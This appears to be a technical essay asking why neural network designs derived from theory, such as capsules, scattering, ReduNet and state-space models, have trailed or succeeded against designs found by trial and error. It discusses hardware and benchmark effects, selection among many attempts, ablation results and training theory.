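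Most standard networks have been selected for how well they train. Researchers usually drop a layout that trains badly in early experiments and spend more time tuning one that trains well. Belilovsky and colleagues point out that the ImageNet networks after VGG came from companies with large-scale systems for searching over architectures and training settings. A derivation includes no such test. A formula for compression or a theory of parts and wholes can describe a good network without making its weights any easier to find by gradient descent.

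Capsule networks are the clearest example of a derived design that is hard to train. Their squashing function passes on at most about 65% of the error signal, which contributes to vanishing gradients in deep versions. *NASCaps* (2020) describes how DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, added a shortcut to reduce this problem. But shortcuts did not make extra capsule layers worthwhile, so weak gradients can't have been the only problem.

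### Capsules on standard chips

Graphics processors and Google's TPUs are fastest at multiplying large matrices. Their software relies on a few heavily optimised routines, called kernels, for the most common operations. Barham and Isard argue in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that this speeds up established models but makes new ideas harder to explore. Their main example came from their own work on capsule networks.

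Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain that an ordinary convolution amounts to one big matrix multiplication, whereas a capsule convolution requires many small ones. The original 2017 capsule network also makes poor use of the weights it fetches from memory. For each image, the matrices that produce the capsules' votes use each weight only once, while the first convolutional layer uses each weight 400 times, once for each position of the filter.

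According to the 2022 survey *Learning with Capsules*, Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the operations and a sixteenth of the weights of their convolutional network. It still ran significantly slower in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main software frameworks, and ran out of memory at much smaller model sizes. On average, each operation must have taken more than four times as long.

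Some compilers can generate kernels for unusual operations automatically, but Barham and Isard found them unreliable. An hour of searching still produced code for an ordinary convolution that ran about eight times slower than it should have. For a capsule operation, the compiler Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to find code that beat a hand-tuned version, and a full network needs many kernels. The fastest practical way to build capsules was from operations the frameworks already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as necessary.

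Small teams fixed part of this. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) started from the most popular PyTorch version of the 2017 network and made it train 2.2 times as fast and classify images 3.8 times as fast. Some of the improvement came from tidier PyTorch code. They also found mistakes in several public versions, so people who wanted to try capsules faced incorrect code as well as slow code. Chen and colleagues later reported a fourfold speed-up for capsule convolutions.

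*CapsAcc* (Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique, 2018) described a chip design specifically for running trained capsule networks and reported significant improvements over a graphics processor. *Ansor* (2020), which introduced a compiler, included capsule convolution in its tests of common operations, but ran that test on an ordinary processor.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had paired backpropagation with convolutional networks by 1989, but the processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips, developed for games and animation, eventually made deep networks practical. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor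 cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

A good idea can therefore look like a failure for decades. Hooker expects specialised chips to make this worse, because a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for models that already have customers. She gives capsule networks as a recent example of an idea poorly suited to existing hardware. She takes no position on whether they would have succeeded on different hardware, and acknowledges that this is hard to know for any idea.

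The hardware lottery is a good explanation of why so few people ran large experiments with capsules, but a poor one of the results of experiments that did finish. Slow hardware makes a network take longer to run, but it doesn't make the network less accurate. Capsule networks already trailed on CIFAR-10, and making all the couplings equal often worked as well as routing and took less computation.

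The other derived designs for image recognition mostly suit standard hardware. Scattering uses ordinary convolutions and can reduce the computation needed in the rest of the network. PCANet's filters are quick to calculate, and CRATE-α runs about as fast as a comparable vision transformer. ReduNet has to store enormous matrices, but that is a problem with the design more than with the chips.

The hardware lottery may matter more for networks with exact symmetries. Brehmer and colleagues' equivariant transformer is one example, as its lead was measured by counting operations rather than training time.

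### Liquid AI's search

Liquid AI grew out of research on liquid time-constant networks, whose units change state over time according to differential equations. When the company designed its LFM2 language models for phones and laptops, it ran a search that tested layers of this kind against simpler ones, which its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes.

The candidates included the liquid time-constant network CfC and Liquid-S4, which combines the liquid approach with a state-space layer. State-space layers update a running summary of a sequence as they read it. The search also covered the ordinary state-space layers S4 and Mamba, standard attention, several forms of attention that need less computation, and short convolutions.

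Liquid AI trained the candidate architectures and scored them on more than 50 internal tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other skills. It also measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and a laptop processor, using the same software it planned to ship. The search discarded any candidate that was too slow or needed too much memory, then kept those with the best combinations of quality, speed and memory.

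For every model size, the search settled on a large number of short convolutions with a few attention layers. The 2.6-billion-weight model has 22 convolution layers and eight attention layers. Each convolution layer computes

output = Linear(C ⊙ Conv(B ⊙ h))

where B, C and h are weighted sums of the input, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the convolution combines just three neighbouring tokens. The multiplications by B and C let the input control which information gets through.

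Many state-space layers already contain a short convolution. The search included versions that kept only this part, which made it something like an ablation. Once the model had a few attention layers to handle distant tokens, adding state-space layers or forms of attention designed to use less compute did not improve overall quality and usually made the model slower or increased its memory use. Liquid AI therefore left out the family of layers its founders were known for.

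This is strong evidence about what works on a phone, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effects of hardware from those of theory. Every candidate had to meet the same limits on speed and memory, so slow layers left less time for the rest of the network. On a chip that ran state-space layers efficiently, the search might have kept some.

Liquid AI's earlier search method, STAR, had judged architectures by how well they predicted text and how much memory their stored attention data needed, but neither measure reliably predicted performance on real tasks and devices. The company found that measuring that performance directly mattered much more than the details of the search. A derived design takes a similar risk when it optimises a formula instead of the task. ReduNet's rate reduction, for example, kept rising long after its accuracy had stopped improving.

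### Separating the causes

Scattering's shortfall against an 18-layer residual network comes almost entirely from weights that can't adapt to the task, since replacing the upper part with trained layers cut the gap on ImageNet to 0.2 points. The same limitation probably explains most of PCANet's shortfall. It doesn't explain the results of capsule networks, which learned their weights end to end. Weak gradients help explain why deeper capsule networks failed, and slow software helps explain why larger ones were rare, but convolutional baselines still matched or beat the shallow ones. CRATE also trains end to end, has shortcut connections and runs well on standard chips, so its remaining gap more likely comes from its assumptions or from a lack of tuning.

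A better test would take one derived layout and set its weights in four ways: by the theory's calculation, by training one layer at a time with labels, by training end to end from the theory's weights, and by training end to end from random weights. It would repeat this for several dataset sizes and tune each version equally. If accuracy jumped once each layer was trained with labels, the calculated weights would be at fault.

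If a derived network still made many mistakes on its training images, its assumptions might rule out the right answer, or training might be failing to find it. Starting from weights adapted from a network that already works would help to tell these apart, because accuracy should stay high if training was the only problem. Recording both the operations and the hours used would reveal a hardware problem, because the design would do well per operation but badly per hour.

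Chan, Yu and colleagues ran a small part of this test for ReduNet on MNIST. Their best result came from starting with the calculated weights and training end to end, but that version still made more than five times as many errors as the ordinary convolutional network that Sabour and colleagues used as a baseline. Because the gap remained after this training, ReduNet's layout and the assumptions behind it probably explain part of it.

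## How much of the gap comes from the choice of tests and the number of attempts?

The choice of tests and the number of attempts both contribute, but they probably don't account for most of the largest gaps. Small tests made several derived designs look better than they were, partly because researchers compared them with badly tuned networks. Established benchmarks make derived designs look worse, because the settings accumulated over years help the designs that people developed on those benchmarks. Famous empirical designs are also the best of many attempts, so they would come out ahead even if derivation worked equally well on average. But neither the tests nor the number of attempts explains why several derived designs became more accurate when researchers followed the derivation less strictly.

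### Why small tests flatter new designs

Researchers often try a new design on handwritten digits first, because training on them takes little compute. On MNIST, though, luck can decide which network comes first. In 2012, scattering beat a trained network there by 43 mistakes to 53. A count of about 50 mistakes varies by roughly 7 from one set of test digits to another, so the difference between two such counts varies by about 10 if the networks' mistakes are unrelated. If both networks tended to misclassify the same digits, a difference of ten would be stronger evidence that scattering was better.

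Such an easy test also hides large differences. PCANet's 11-point deficit on CIFAR-10 had been only 0.2 points on MNIST.

Another weakness of tests with few training images is that the usual training settings don't suit them. Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021), in *Tune It or Don't Use It*, trained an ordinary wide residual network on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the full training set. It was about 46% accurate with typical default settings and about 58% accurate with the best learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay. Most papers on learning from small datasets had compared their new method with a baseline that had little or no tuning.

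Brigato and colleagues' results weaken the case for scattering on small training sets, where it had looked strongest. With 500 training images, Oyallon and colleagues' scattering hybrid beat an ordinary network that was 46.5% accurate. Brigato and colleagues got similar accuracy with default settings, and their tuned network was about three points more accurate than the hybrid. However, the test images differed slightly, and tuning would probably help the hybrid too.

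In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison by tuning every method, including the baseline. They tested ten specialised methods, including the scattering hybrid, on everyday objects, birds, skin lesions, satellite images and medieval handwriting. Tuning improved the baseline by about 13 points on average. Only one specialised method clearly beat the tuned baseline, and it dates from 2019, two years after the scattering hybrid. Scattering may still help when labelled images are scarce, but much of its reported advantage probably came from comparing it with an untuned baseline.

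### What a modern training recipe adds

On the full ImageNet, the training recipe matters less than this but still more than many changes to the architecture. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) left the 50-layer residual network unchanged and modernised its training. They trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 90, blended images together, and changed the optimiser and the way errors were scored. Accuracy rose from 75.3% with the original recipe to 80.4%. Comparing a new design trained with a modern recipe against the old published figure therefore gives the new design an advantage of about five points.

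In CRATE's first results, a small vision transformer trained with a simple recipe was 72.4% accurate, 1.6 points better than CRATE-Base. A vision transformer of the same size reached 80.6% with the recipe that Wightman and colleagues developed for residual networks, also without extra images. CRATE might gain as much from better training, or much less, so the 1.6-point gap is a poor guide to how the two designs compare at their best.

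Training both networks with the same recipe doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Wightman and colleagues developed one recipe for the 50-layer residual network and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, then trained each network with both recipes.

| Network | Recipe developed for the residual network | Recipe developed for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 50-layer residual network | 79.9% | 79.2% |
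| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network scored higher than the other when both were trained with its own recipe. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, DeiT-S scored higher with both recipes, though by only 0.2 points with the residual network's.

Derived designs usually have to borrow a training recipe from another design, as Oyallon and colleagues' hybrid did. The table suggests that borrowing one lowers the score by about a point when both designs are standard networks. The drop could be larger for a design that works very differently.

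### How established benchmarks favour established designs

Rankings also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 language models by their scores on every combination of four of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. The 70 combinations produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another in the top three places. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) still describes rankings as unstable when researchers compare many models and change the tasks even modestly.

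A comparison of 32 computer vision models on 19 tasks found that rankings also varied with the task. Some tasks used ordinary photographs, some used medical and satellite images, and some involved judging distances in a scene. The best model differed among these three groups, and on some individual tasks the ranking was roughly the reverse of the overall one.

A new kind of network can also be at a disadvantage if it arrives after a benchmark is well known, because researchers have already worked out many tricks for scoring well on that benchmark and the new network may not be able to use them. Dehghani and colleagues observe that most papers proposing improvements to the vision transformer start from its published pretrained weights and copy its settings. Someone who changes one part of a vision transformer can reuse most of those weights, while someone who builds a capsule network has to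 train it from scratch and find good settings for it. Reviewers add to the difficulty by asking for results on the standard benchmark, where a new approach has to compete immediately with carefully tuned models.

The studies that Dehghani and colleagues review mostly found that years of testing on the same data had caused little overfitting, both on popular image datasets and in machine learning competitions. The progress of empirical designs on ImageNet therefore looks mostly real, and not a result of networks that suit only those images.

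Changing the tasks can easily reorder models with similar scores, but most of the gaps in this history are much wider. In Oyallon and Mallat's 2014 comparison, scattering trailed trained networks by 8.6 to 27 points on all four object collections, so replacing one collection of photographs with another would not have put it ahead. Scattering might have led on a different kind of test, and both it and PCANet would have looked competitive for longer if the field had focused mainly on textures or carefully aligned faces.

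### The best of many attempts

ResNet and the transformer are famous because they did better than a great many designs that few people remember. Far fewer people have tried to derive an architecture from first principles than to find one by trial and error. That difference alone can create a gap.

Suppose that deriving a design and finding one by experiment work equally well, so that every design's quality comes from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If researchers try n designs, then according to *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), the best should on average lie this many standard deviations above the mean:

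E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a single design falls below x. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

E(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

If scores for empirical and derived designs follow the same normal distribution, the best of 1,000 empirical designs would be expected to score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 derived designs 1.87. The best empirical design would be 1.37 standard deviations ahead, even though neither method is better. For the best derived design to match it, derived designs would have to be 1.37 standard deviations better on average, so a typical one would beat about 91% of empirical designs.

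Nobody has counted the real attempts, so 1,000 and 20 are illustrations. The exact totals matter less than one might expect because each further attempt adds less than the one before. Going from 20 attempts to 1,000 adds 1.37 standard deviations, but another fifty-fold increase, to 50,000, adds only about 1.0.

The formula works well in a case where the attempts differ only by luck. Wightman and colleagues trained the same residual network 100 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The average accuracy was 79.72% and the standard deviation was 0.10 points, so the formula predicts 79.97% for the best run. The actual best was 79.98%. Its lead of a quarter of a point over the average was mostly luck, and a different run came first on ImageNet-V2.

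Differences between designs are partly real, so the best of 1,000 designs really would be better than most, but this advantage would come from the number of trials rather than the method of trial and error. Its size in points depends on how much designs vary. For 1.37 standard deviations to cover scattering's 9.5-point deficit on CIFAR-10 in 2014, the standard deviation would have to be about 7 points.

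The calculation also treats each attempt as independent, but researchers usually build on the best design so far, as ResNet built on VGG. Building on earlier improvements can find a better design than the same number of independent guesses.

### How often empirical designs fail

Published changes to the transformer have already been selected once, since their inventors reported that they helped. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in a single codebase. They used the same training settings for nearly all of them and kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly equal where possible.

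Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly small adjustments, such as a different non-linear function, or made the model slower or larger. Other helpful changes came from people who had worked in the same codebase, which suggests that some gains depend on details of the software. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the implementations were correct.

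Sharing one set of training settings could have handicapped the modified models, as the comparison between DeiT-S and the residual network shows. Narang and colleagues tested this on one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tried 25 further configurations, and only two improved on the first result. The better of the two reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard transformer's 2.182. They argue that a useful change should work without special tuning, but this requirement also favours designs that resemble the existing one.

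Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 newer changes in a language model with 1.2 billion weights. With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false winner is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. After allowing for this, they found only two clear improvements, and one failed to train in a model with 3 billion weights.

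All seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But Zhao and colleagues trained the standard model only once at that size, so if that run was unlucky, all seven would look better than they are.

Their results also show that a bell curve describes this kind of search poorly. At 1.2 billion weights, the 19 changes averaged 1.4 points below the standard model, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. On a bell curve, the best of them should have been about 6 points above the standard model. It was only 0.9 points above, while the worst was 16 points below. A well-tuned design is easy to break and hard to improve much, so further attempts to modify one gain less than the formula predicts. Entirely new designs may vary more, but nobody has measured that in the same way.

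Judging derivation by comparing capsule networks with ResNet means comparing an ordinary attempt with a rare success. A typical architecture found by trial and error also fails to improve on the standard design when someone else tests it.

### An automated search for architectures

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that automates trial and error. Language models propose an architecture, write the code, train the network and analyse the result before proposing the next one. The system worked on linear attention, a family of alternatives to standard attention that use less computation because it grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It started from an existing design called DeltaNet.

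The search ran 1,773 experiments with small models of about 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues enlarged about 150 of them to 340 million weights, selected the 105 that did best against existing designs, and then trained five of these with 1.3 billion weights. The best improved average accuracy over DeltaNet by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a leading design by human researchers. The five gained 0.56 points on average, and the weakest gained only 0.07. The five models also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed more memory.

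The 105 selected designs relied mostly on convolutions and gating, in which the input controls how much information passes through. They rarely used exotic ideas, such as mechanisms inspired by physics. Liquid AI's search had also selected gated short convolutions, along with a few attention layers. Xu and colleagues had a language model judge where each component of the designs came from.

| Origin of component | 105 selected designs | Other designs |
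|---|---|---|
| Published research | 48.6% | 51.9% |
| Results of earlier experiments in the search | 44.8% | 37.7% |
| Original idea | 6.6% | 10.4% |

The selected designs drew more on earlier experiments and less on original ideas, as one would expect if improving proven parts works better than inventing new ones. But the difference in originality is small and relies on labels assigned by the language model. The system also used a knowledge base that people had compiled from about 100 papers on linear attention, which steered it towards familiar components. A short rerun using a knowledge base compiled by a language model instead gave similar results.

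The set-up favoured gating and convolution in other ways too. A third of each design's score came from a language model acting as judge, and Xu and colleagues set the judge's scale so that Gated DeltaNet, an existing design with gating, received the top mark of 10 and DeltaNet received 5. The models in the search also contained short convolutions from the start. Some of the convergence therefore reflects the search's starting point and scoring method.

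We also can't learn much about derivation from this result, because borrowing a mechanism from physics is different from deriving an architecture from a principle, and an original idea may have no theory behind it.

### A brain-inspired model and its training loop

People can also credit a design's principle with a result that came from something else. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network of 27 million weights with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. Its inventors took the idea from the way the brain processes information at several speeds. They reported 41% accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The result attracted a lot of attention because the model was so small.

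ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured a score of 32% on a hidden set of puzzles and still considered this impressive for a model of this size. It then changed one component at a time. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that replacing the two modules with a plain transformer of the same size lowered the score by at most about 5 points, although nobody had tuned the transformer. The two modules also used more computation, which may explain some of the difference.

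An outer loop that fed the model's answer back in for correction mattered much more. Allowing one round of correction during training added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the accuracy. The loop helped mostly by improving the training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

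The choice of training puzzles also mattered. When ARC Prize trained the model only on the worked examples from the public test puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when it also trained on 560 other puzzles. Most of its performance therefore came from learning the rules of those particular puzzles. The model identified each puzzle by a number and could not attempt one whose number it had not seen in training.

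The Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor, kept the refinement loop and did better with 7 million weights, about a quarter as many. ARC Prize reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes 10.75 points of the model's accuracy to a vote among 1,000 answers to altered versions of each puzzle. The model's accuracy was zero when it was not given the correct puzzle number.

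The ablation of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model resembles the tests that removed routing from capsule networks. In both cases, a plain replacement performed nearly as well as, or better than, the component based on theory. Without the ablation, the model would have looked like a success for brain-inspired design.

### What selection leaves unexplained

The number of attempts helps explain why the best empirical designs are so good, but not why derived designs improved when researchers loosened the derivation. Zarka and colleagues' scattering network gained 3.6 points on ImageNet this way, and CRATE also became more accurate. These comparisons involved only a handful of versions. If six versions were equally good and differed only by luck, the best should score about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. With the standard deviation of 0.1 points that Wightman and colleagues measured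 on ImageNet, that is 0.13 points, far less than the scattering network's gain.

Most changes to a standard transformer made little difference or did harm, but several changes that loosened a derivation produced clear gains. Researchers may not have published failed attempts at loosening, and some of the looser versions had more weights. Still, the gains are large enough to suggest that some of the derived rules were themselves reducing accuracy.

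## Which derived designs succeeded, and what set them apart?

Several derived designs are in wide use, mostly in networks for text and other sequences. In the LSTM, state-space models such as Mamba, and DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections, theory shaped one part of the network and training set the weights. Researchers then often changed or removed some of the theory-based features after running experiments. Some failed designs also fit this pattern, so it doesn't reliably predict which derived designs will work. Theory has a slightly better record when applied to training instead of network layout.

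### The LSTM's memory cell

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read, called its state. In the simplest version, the state is a single number h:

h_t = σ(w·h_{t−1} + v·x_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t, w and v are weights, and σ is a non-linear function. As in a deep network without shortcuts, backpropagation multiplies the error signal at every step, here by w times the slope of σ. If that product stays well below 1, the signal fades. If it is always 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Either way, the network struggles to learn that an early input matters for a late output. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, as his supervisor Jürgen Schmidhuber recalls on the website Serious Science.

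Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, derived a remedy from this analysis. Their network, the LSTM, keeps its memory in a cell c that changes only by addition:

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t·g_t

The input gate i_t, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the new information g_t enters the cell. A small increase in the cell's previous value, c_{t−1}, raises its current value, c_t, by the same amount, so each step back along the cell multiplies the error signal by exactly 1. An output gate controls when the cell's value reaches the rest of the network. Training sets all the weights, including those that operate the gates.

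The LSTM could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. Willamette University's course page *Long Short-Term Memory* describes a test in which a network learns an artificial grammar with long-range dependencies. The LSTM always succeeded, usually after about 10,000 strings, while an earlier kind of recurrent network succeeded only sometimes, after about 100,000.

Later versions added a forget gate f_t, which lets the cell clear old contents:

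c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·g_t

This gives up the exact guarantee, because each step back now multiplies the error signal by f_t. If f_t stays at 0.99, about 37% of the signal remains after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000. During training, the network learns how long each cell should remember.

The theory explains the LSTM's success well, but other designs also follow from it. *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (Le, Jaitly and Hinton, 2015) proposed a simpler remedy for the same problem, using a plain recurrent network whose weights initially copy the state from one step to the next.

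### HiPPO and S4

*State-space models* also address long memory, but they began with a different question: what should a state of fixed size record about everything the network has read? The answer in *HiPPO* (2020) was the coefficients of the polynomial that best fits the signal so far. With two coefficients, the updates are

dc₀/dt = (u − c₀)/t

dc₁/dt = (√3(u − c₀) − 2c₁)/t

where u is the current input and t is the time since the start. The first coefficient is the average so far, and the second measures whether the signal has been rising or falling. Further coefficients record finer detail. The constants in these equations form a matrix that follows entirely from the mathematics, without any training.

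S4, introduced in 2021, built a trainable layer around this idea:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

The state is x and the output is y. The matrix A starts from HiPPO's values, and training then adjusts it. The layer converts the equation into steps of size Δ to handle separate tokens. The state passes through no non-linear function between steps, so the layer can process the whole sequence in parallel during training.

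S4 did very well on the Long Range Arena, a set of long-sequence tests on which transformers mostly perform poorly. In the hardest test, Path-X, the model receives an image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and must determine whether a path joins two points. S4 was 96.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later versions simplified the matrix. S4D kept only its diagonal entries, so each part of the state evolves separately, and initialized them with simple values inspired by HiPPO. It performed about as well as S4, which raised the question of how much the polynomial theory mattered.

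### Rebuilding S4 without the polynomials

In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023), Orvieto, Smith and colleagues started from an ordinary recurrent layer and changed one thing at a time. Each row of the table keeps the changes above it, except the last, which gives S4's published results. ListOps tests nested operations on lists of numbers, and Pathfinder is a smaller version of Path-X.

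| Recurrent layer | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | ListOps | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9% | 43.9% | Chance |
| No non-linear function between steps | 72.2% | 50.4% | Chance |
| Diagonal matrix of complex numbers | 86.5% | 58.8% | Chance |
| Each number stored as a size and an angle | 85.4% | 60.5% | 65.4% |
| Sizes always below 1 | 87.2% | 59.4% | 93.5% |
| Starting sizes tuned | 88.1% | 59.4% | 94.4% |
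| Inputs rescaled | 89.0% | 60.2% | 95.1% |
| S4 | 91.1% | 59.6% | 94.2% |

In the diagonal version, each part of the state multiplies its previous value by a complex number λ, so an input from k steps ago has weight λ^k. The size of λ has to be close to 1 for long memory, but below 1 to keep the state from exploding. Orvieto and colleagues therefore write

λ = exp(−exp(ν) + iθ)

which has a size below 1 whatever values training gives to ν and θ. They also multiply the inputs by √(1 − |λ|²) at the start of training. Without this factor, random inputs accumulate in the state, and at |λ| = 0.999 the state's average squared size becomes 500 times that of a single input.

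On Path-X, the rebuilt layer also needed small starting angles. With them it reached 94.2%, slightly below S4 and below the 97.5% that Orvieto and colleagues obtained with S4D. Most of S4's performance therefore came from keeping signals stable over many steps rather than from polynomials. Hochreiter had analysed a closely related problem in 1991.

HiPPO may still have helped researchers find the design. Martin and Cundy had already trained networks with linear recurrence in parallel, on sequences of a million steps, in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017), but S4 drew attention to such layers for long-range tasks. The theory also led to suitable values of λ. With a step size of 0.001, a typical HiPPO-inspired starting value gives |λ| = 0.9995.

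### Mamba and its successors

S4 applies the same A, B and Δ to every token. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, calculates Δ and B from the current token:

h_t = e^(Δ_t·A)·h_{t−1} + Δ_t·B_t·x_t

If A is −1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99% of the state and lets in little of the new token, while a step of 3 keeps only 5% of the state. The step size therefore works much like the LSTM's gates. Mamba also replaced S4's complex numbers with real ones, and Mamba-2 further simplified A to one number per head.

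The theory sometimes came after the code. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the original Mamba paper described a standard way to turn the continuous equation into steps, but the released code used a shortcut with no theoretical justification. They justified the shortcut and derived a more accurate rule, which gives the previous token a weight of (1 − λ)Δe^(ΔA) and the current token a weight of λΔ. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the complex λ above.

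According to numerical analysis, λ should be close to ½. In a model with 440 million weights, Lahoti and colleagues got slightly better results by learning λ during training. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.72 with a learned λ, 15.76 with λ fixed at ½ and 15.81 with the old rule. Adding learned constants to B and C, a change that didn't come from the integration theory, made a much larger difference. Without them, perplexity was 16.49.

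Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* that λ was useful for a different reason from the one in the derivation. For a simplified model, they proved that if the inputs and state change gradually between tokens, every choice of λ gives the same result in the limit. Text doesn't change gradually, and some early heads in trained models forget almost everything within two tokens. Many of these heads use a small λ to keep the current token out of their output and pass on the previous one.

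Resetting λ to ½ in one early layer of a trained model lowered its score by 9 to 20 percentage points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Fixing λ at ½ from the start of training did little harm, because those models learned another way to exclude the current token.

Mamba-3 also brought back complex numbers, and the theory correctly predicted both a failure and its remedy. To tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, a model has to flip its state at each 1. Mamba-2 can't do this because it can only shrink its state by a positive factor. Multiplying by a complex number can rotate the state half a turn, and a second half-turn restores it. On a scale where guessing scores 0, Mamba-3 scored 100 on this task, compared with 2.27 without the rotations and 0.90 for Mamba-2. Designers had dropped complex numbers because they didn't seem to help with language, and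 so had removed a part that another kind of task needed.

The third change, motivated by hardware, does more calculation with each piece of data fetched from memory, so it adds little time to text generation. With 1.5 billion weights, Mamba-3 with this change averaged 57.6% on a set of language tests, compared with 56.4% without it and 55.4% for a transformer.

A fixed-size state still loses details. On one test of extracting information from documents, the transformer scored 58.4% and the basic Mamba-3 scored 23.4%, while a hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 65.9%. Lahoti and colleagues expect fixed-state layers to appear mainly in hybrids. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS already combine Mamba layers with attention. This makes the state-space layer one of the most successful derived components, though little of the HiPPO derivation remains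 in it.

### A constraint on hyper-connections

A residual network carries information between layers along a single stream, to which each block adds its output. Hyper-connections, an empirical design from 2024, use several parallel streams and learn how to mix them:

x_{l+1} = H_l·x_l + (the new output of layer l)

Each row of x_l is one stream, and the matrix H_l mixes the streams. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which this mixing accounted for most of the benefit. But in a model with 27 billion weights, the training error jumped after about 12,000 steps.

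This happened because a signal crossing many layers is multiplied by each layer's mixing matrix in turn. If each matrix amplifies the signal by only 10%, it grows about 3,000-fold in 84 layers. Xie and colleagues measured a peak amplification of nearly 3,000-fold.

Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every entry of H_l to be zero or positive and every row and column to sum to 1. If two streams hold 10 and 0, for example, a matrix that keeps 80% of each stream and swaps 20% gives 8 and 2, so the total stays at 10. Multiplying by any number of such matrices can't increase the overall size of the signal. The network enforces the constraint approximately, by rescaling the rows and columns alternately 20 times, and this reduced the peak amplification to about 1.6. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer.

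| Test | Ordinary shortcuts | Hyper-connections | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8% | 48.9% | 51.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0% | 26.4% | 26.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Average of all eight tests | 53.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% |

The empirical component provided most of the improvement in accuracy, and the theory made training at scale safer. DeepSeek adopted the constraint in its next generation of models, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. The theory shows that the constraint is enough to prevent runaway amplification, but doesn't rule out that a looser one would also work. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint limits what the connections can express, and proposes a different one.

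### Theory applied to training

Some theories prescribe how to train a network but not its architecture. One example is maximal update parametrization (µP), which *Tensor Programs V* (2022) used to transfer training settings from small networks to large ones. This is useful because trying many learning rates on a very large model is too expensive.

The rule follows from how sums grow. A unit in a layer of width d adds up d inputs. With random starting weights, the terms partly cancel, so the sum grows only as √d, and giving the weights a variance of 1/d keeps it steady. Training updates tend to reinforce one another, so their combined effect grows as d, and the learning rate has to shrink as 1/d. If a learning rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.000625 at a width of 4,096.

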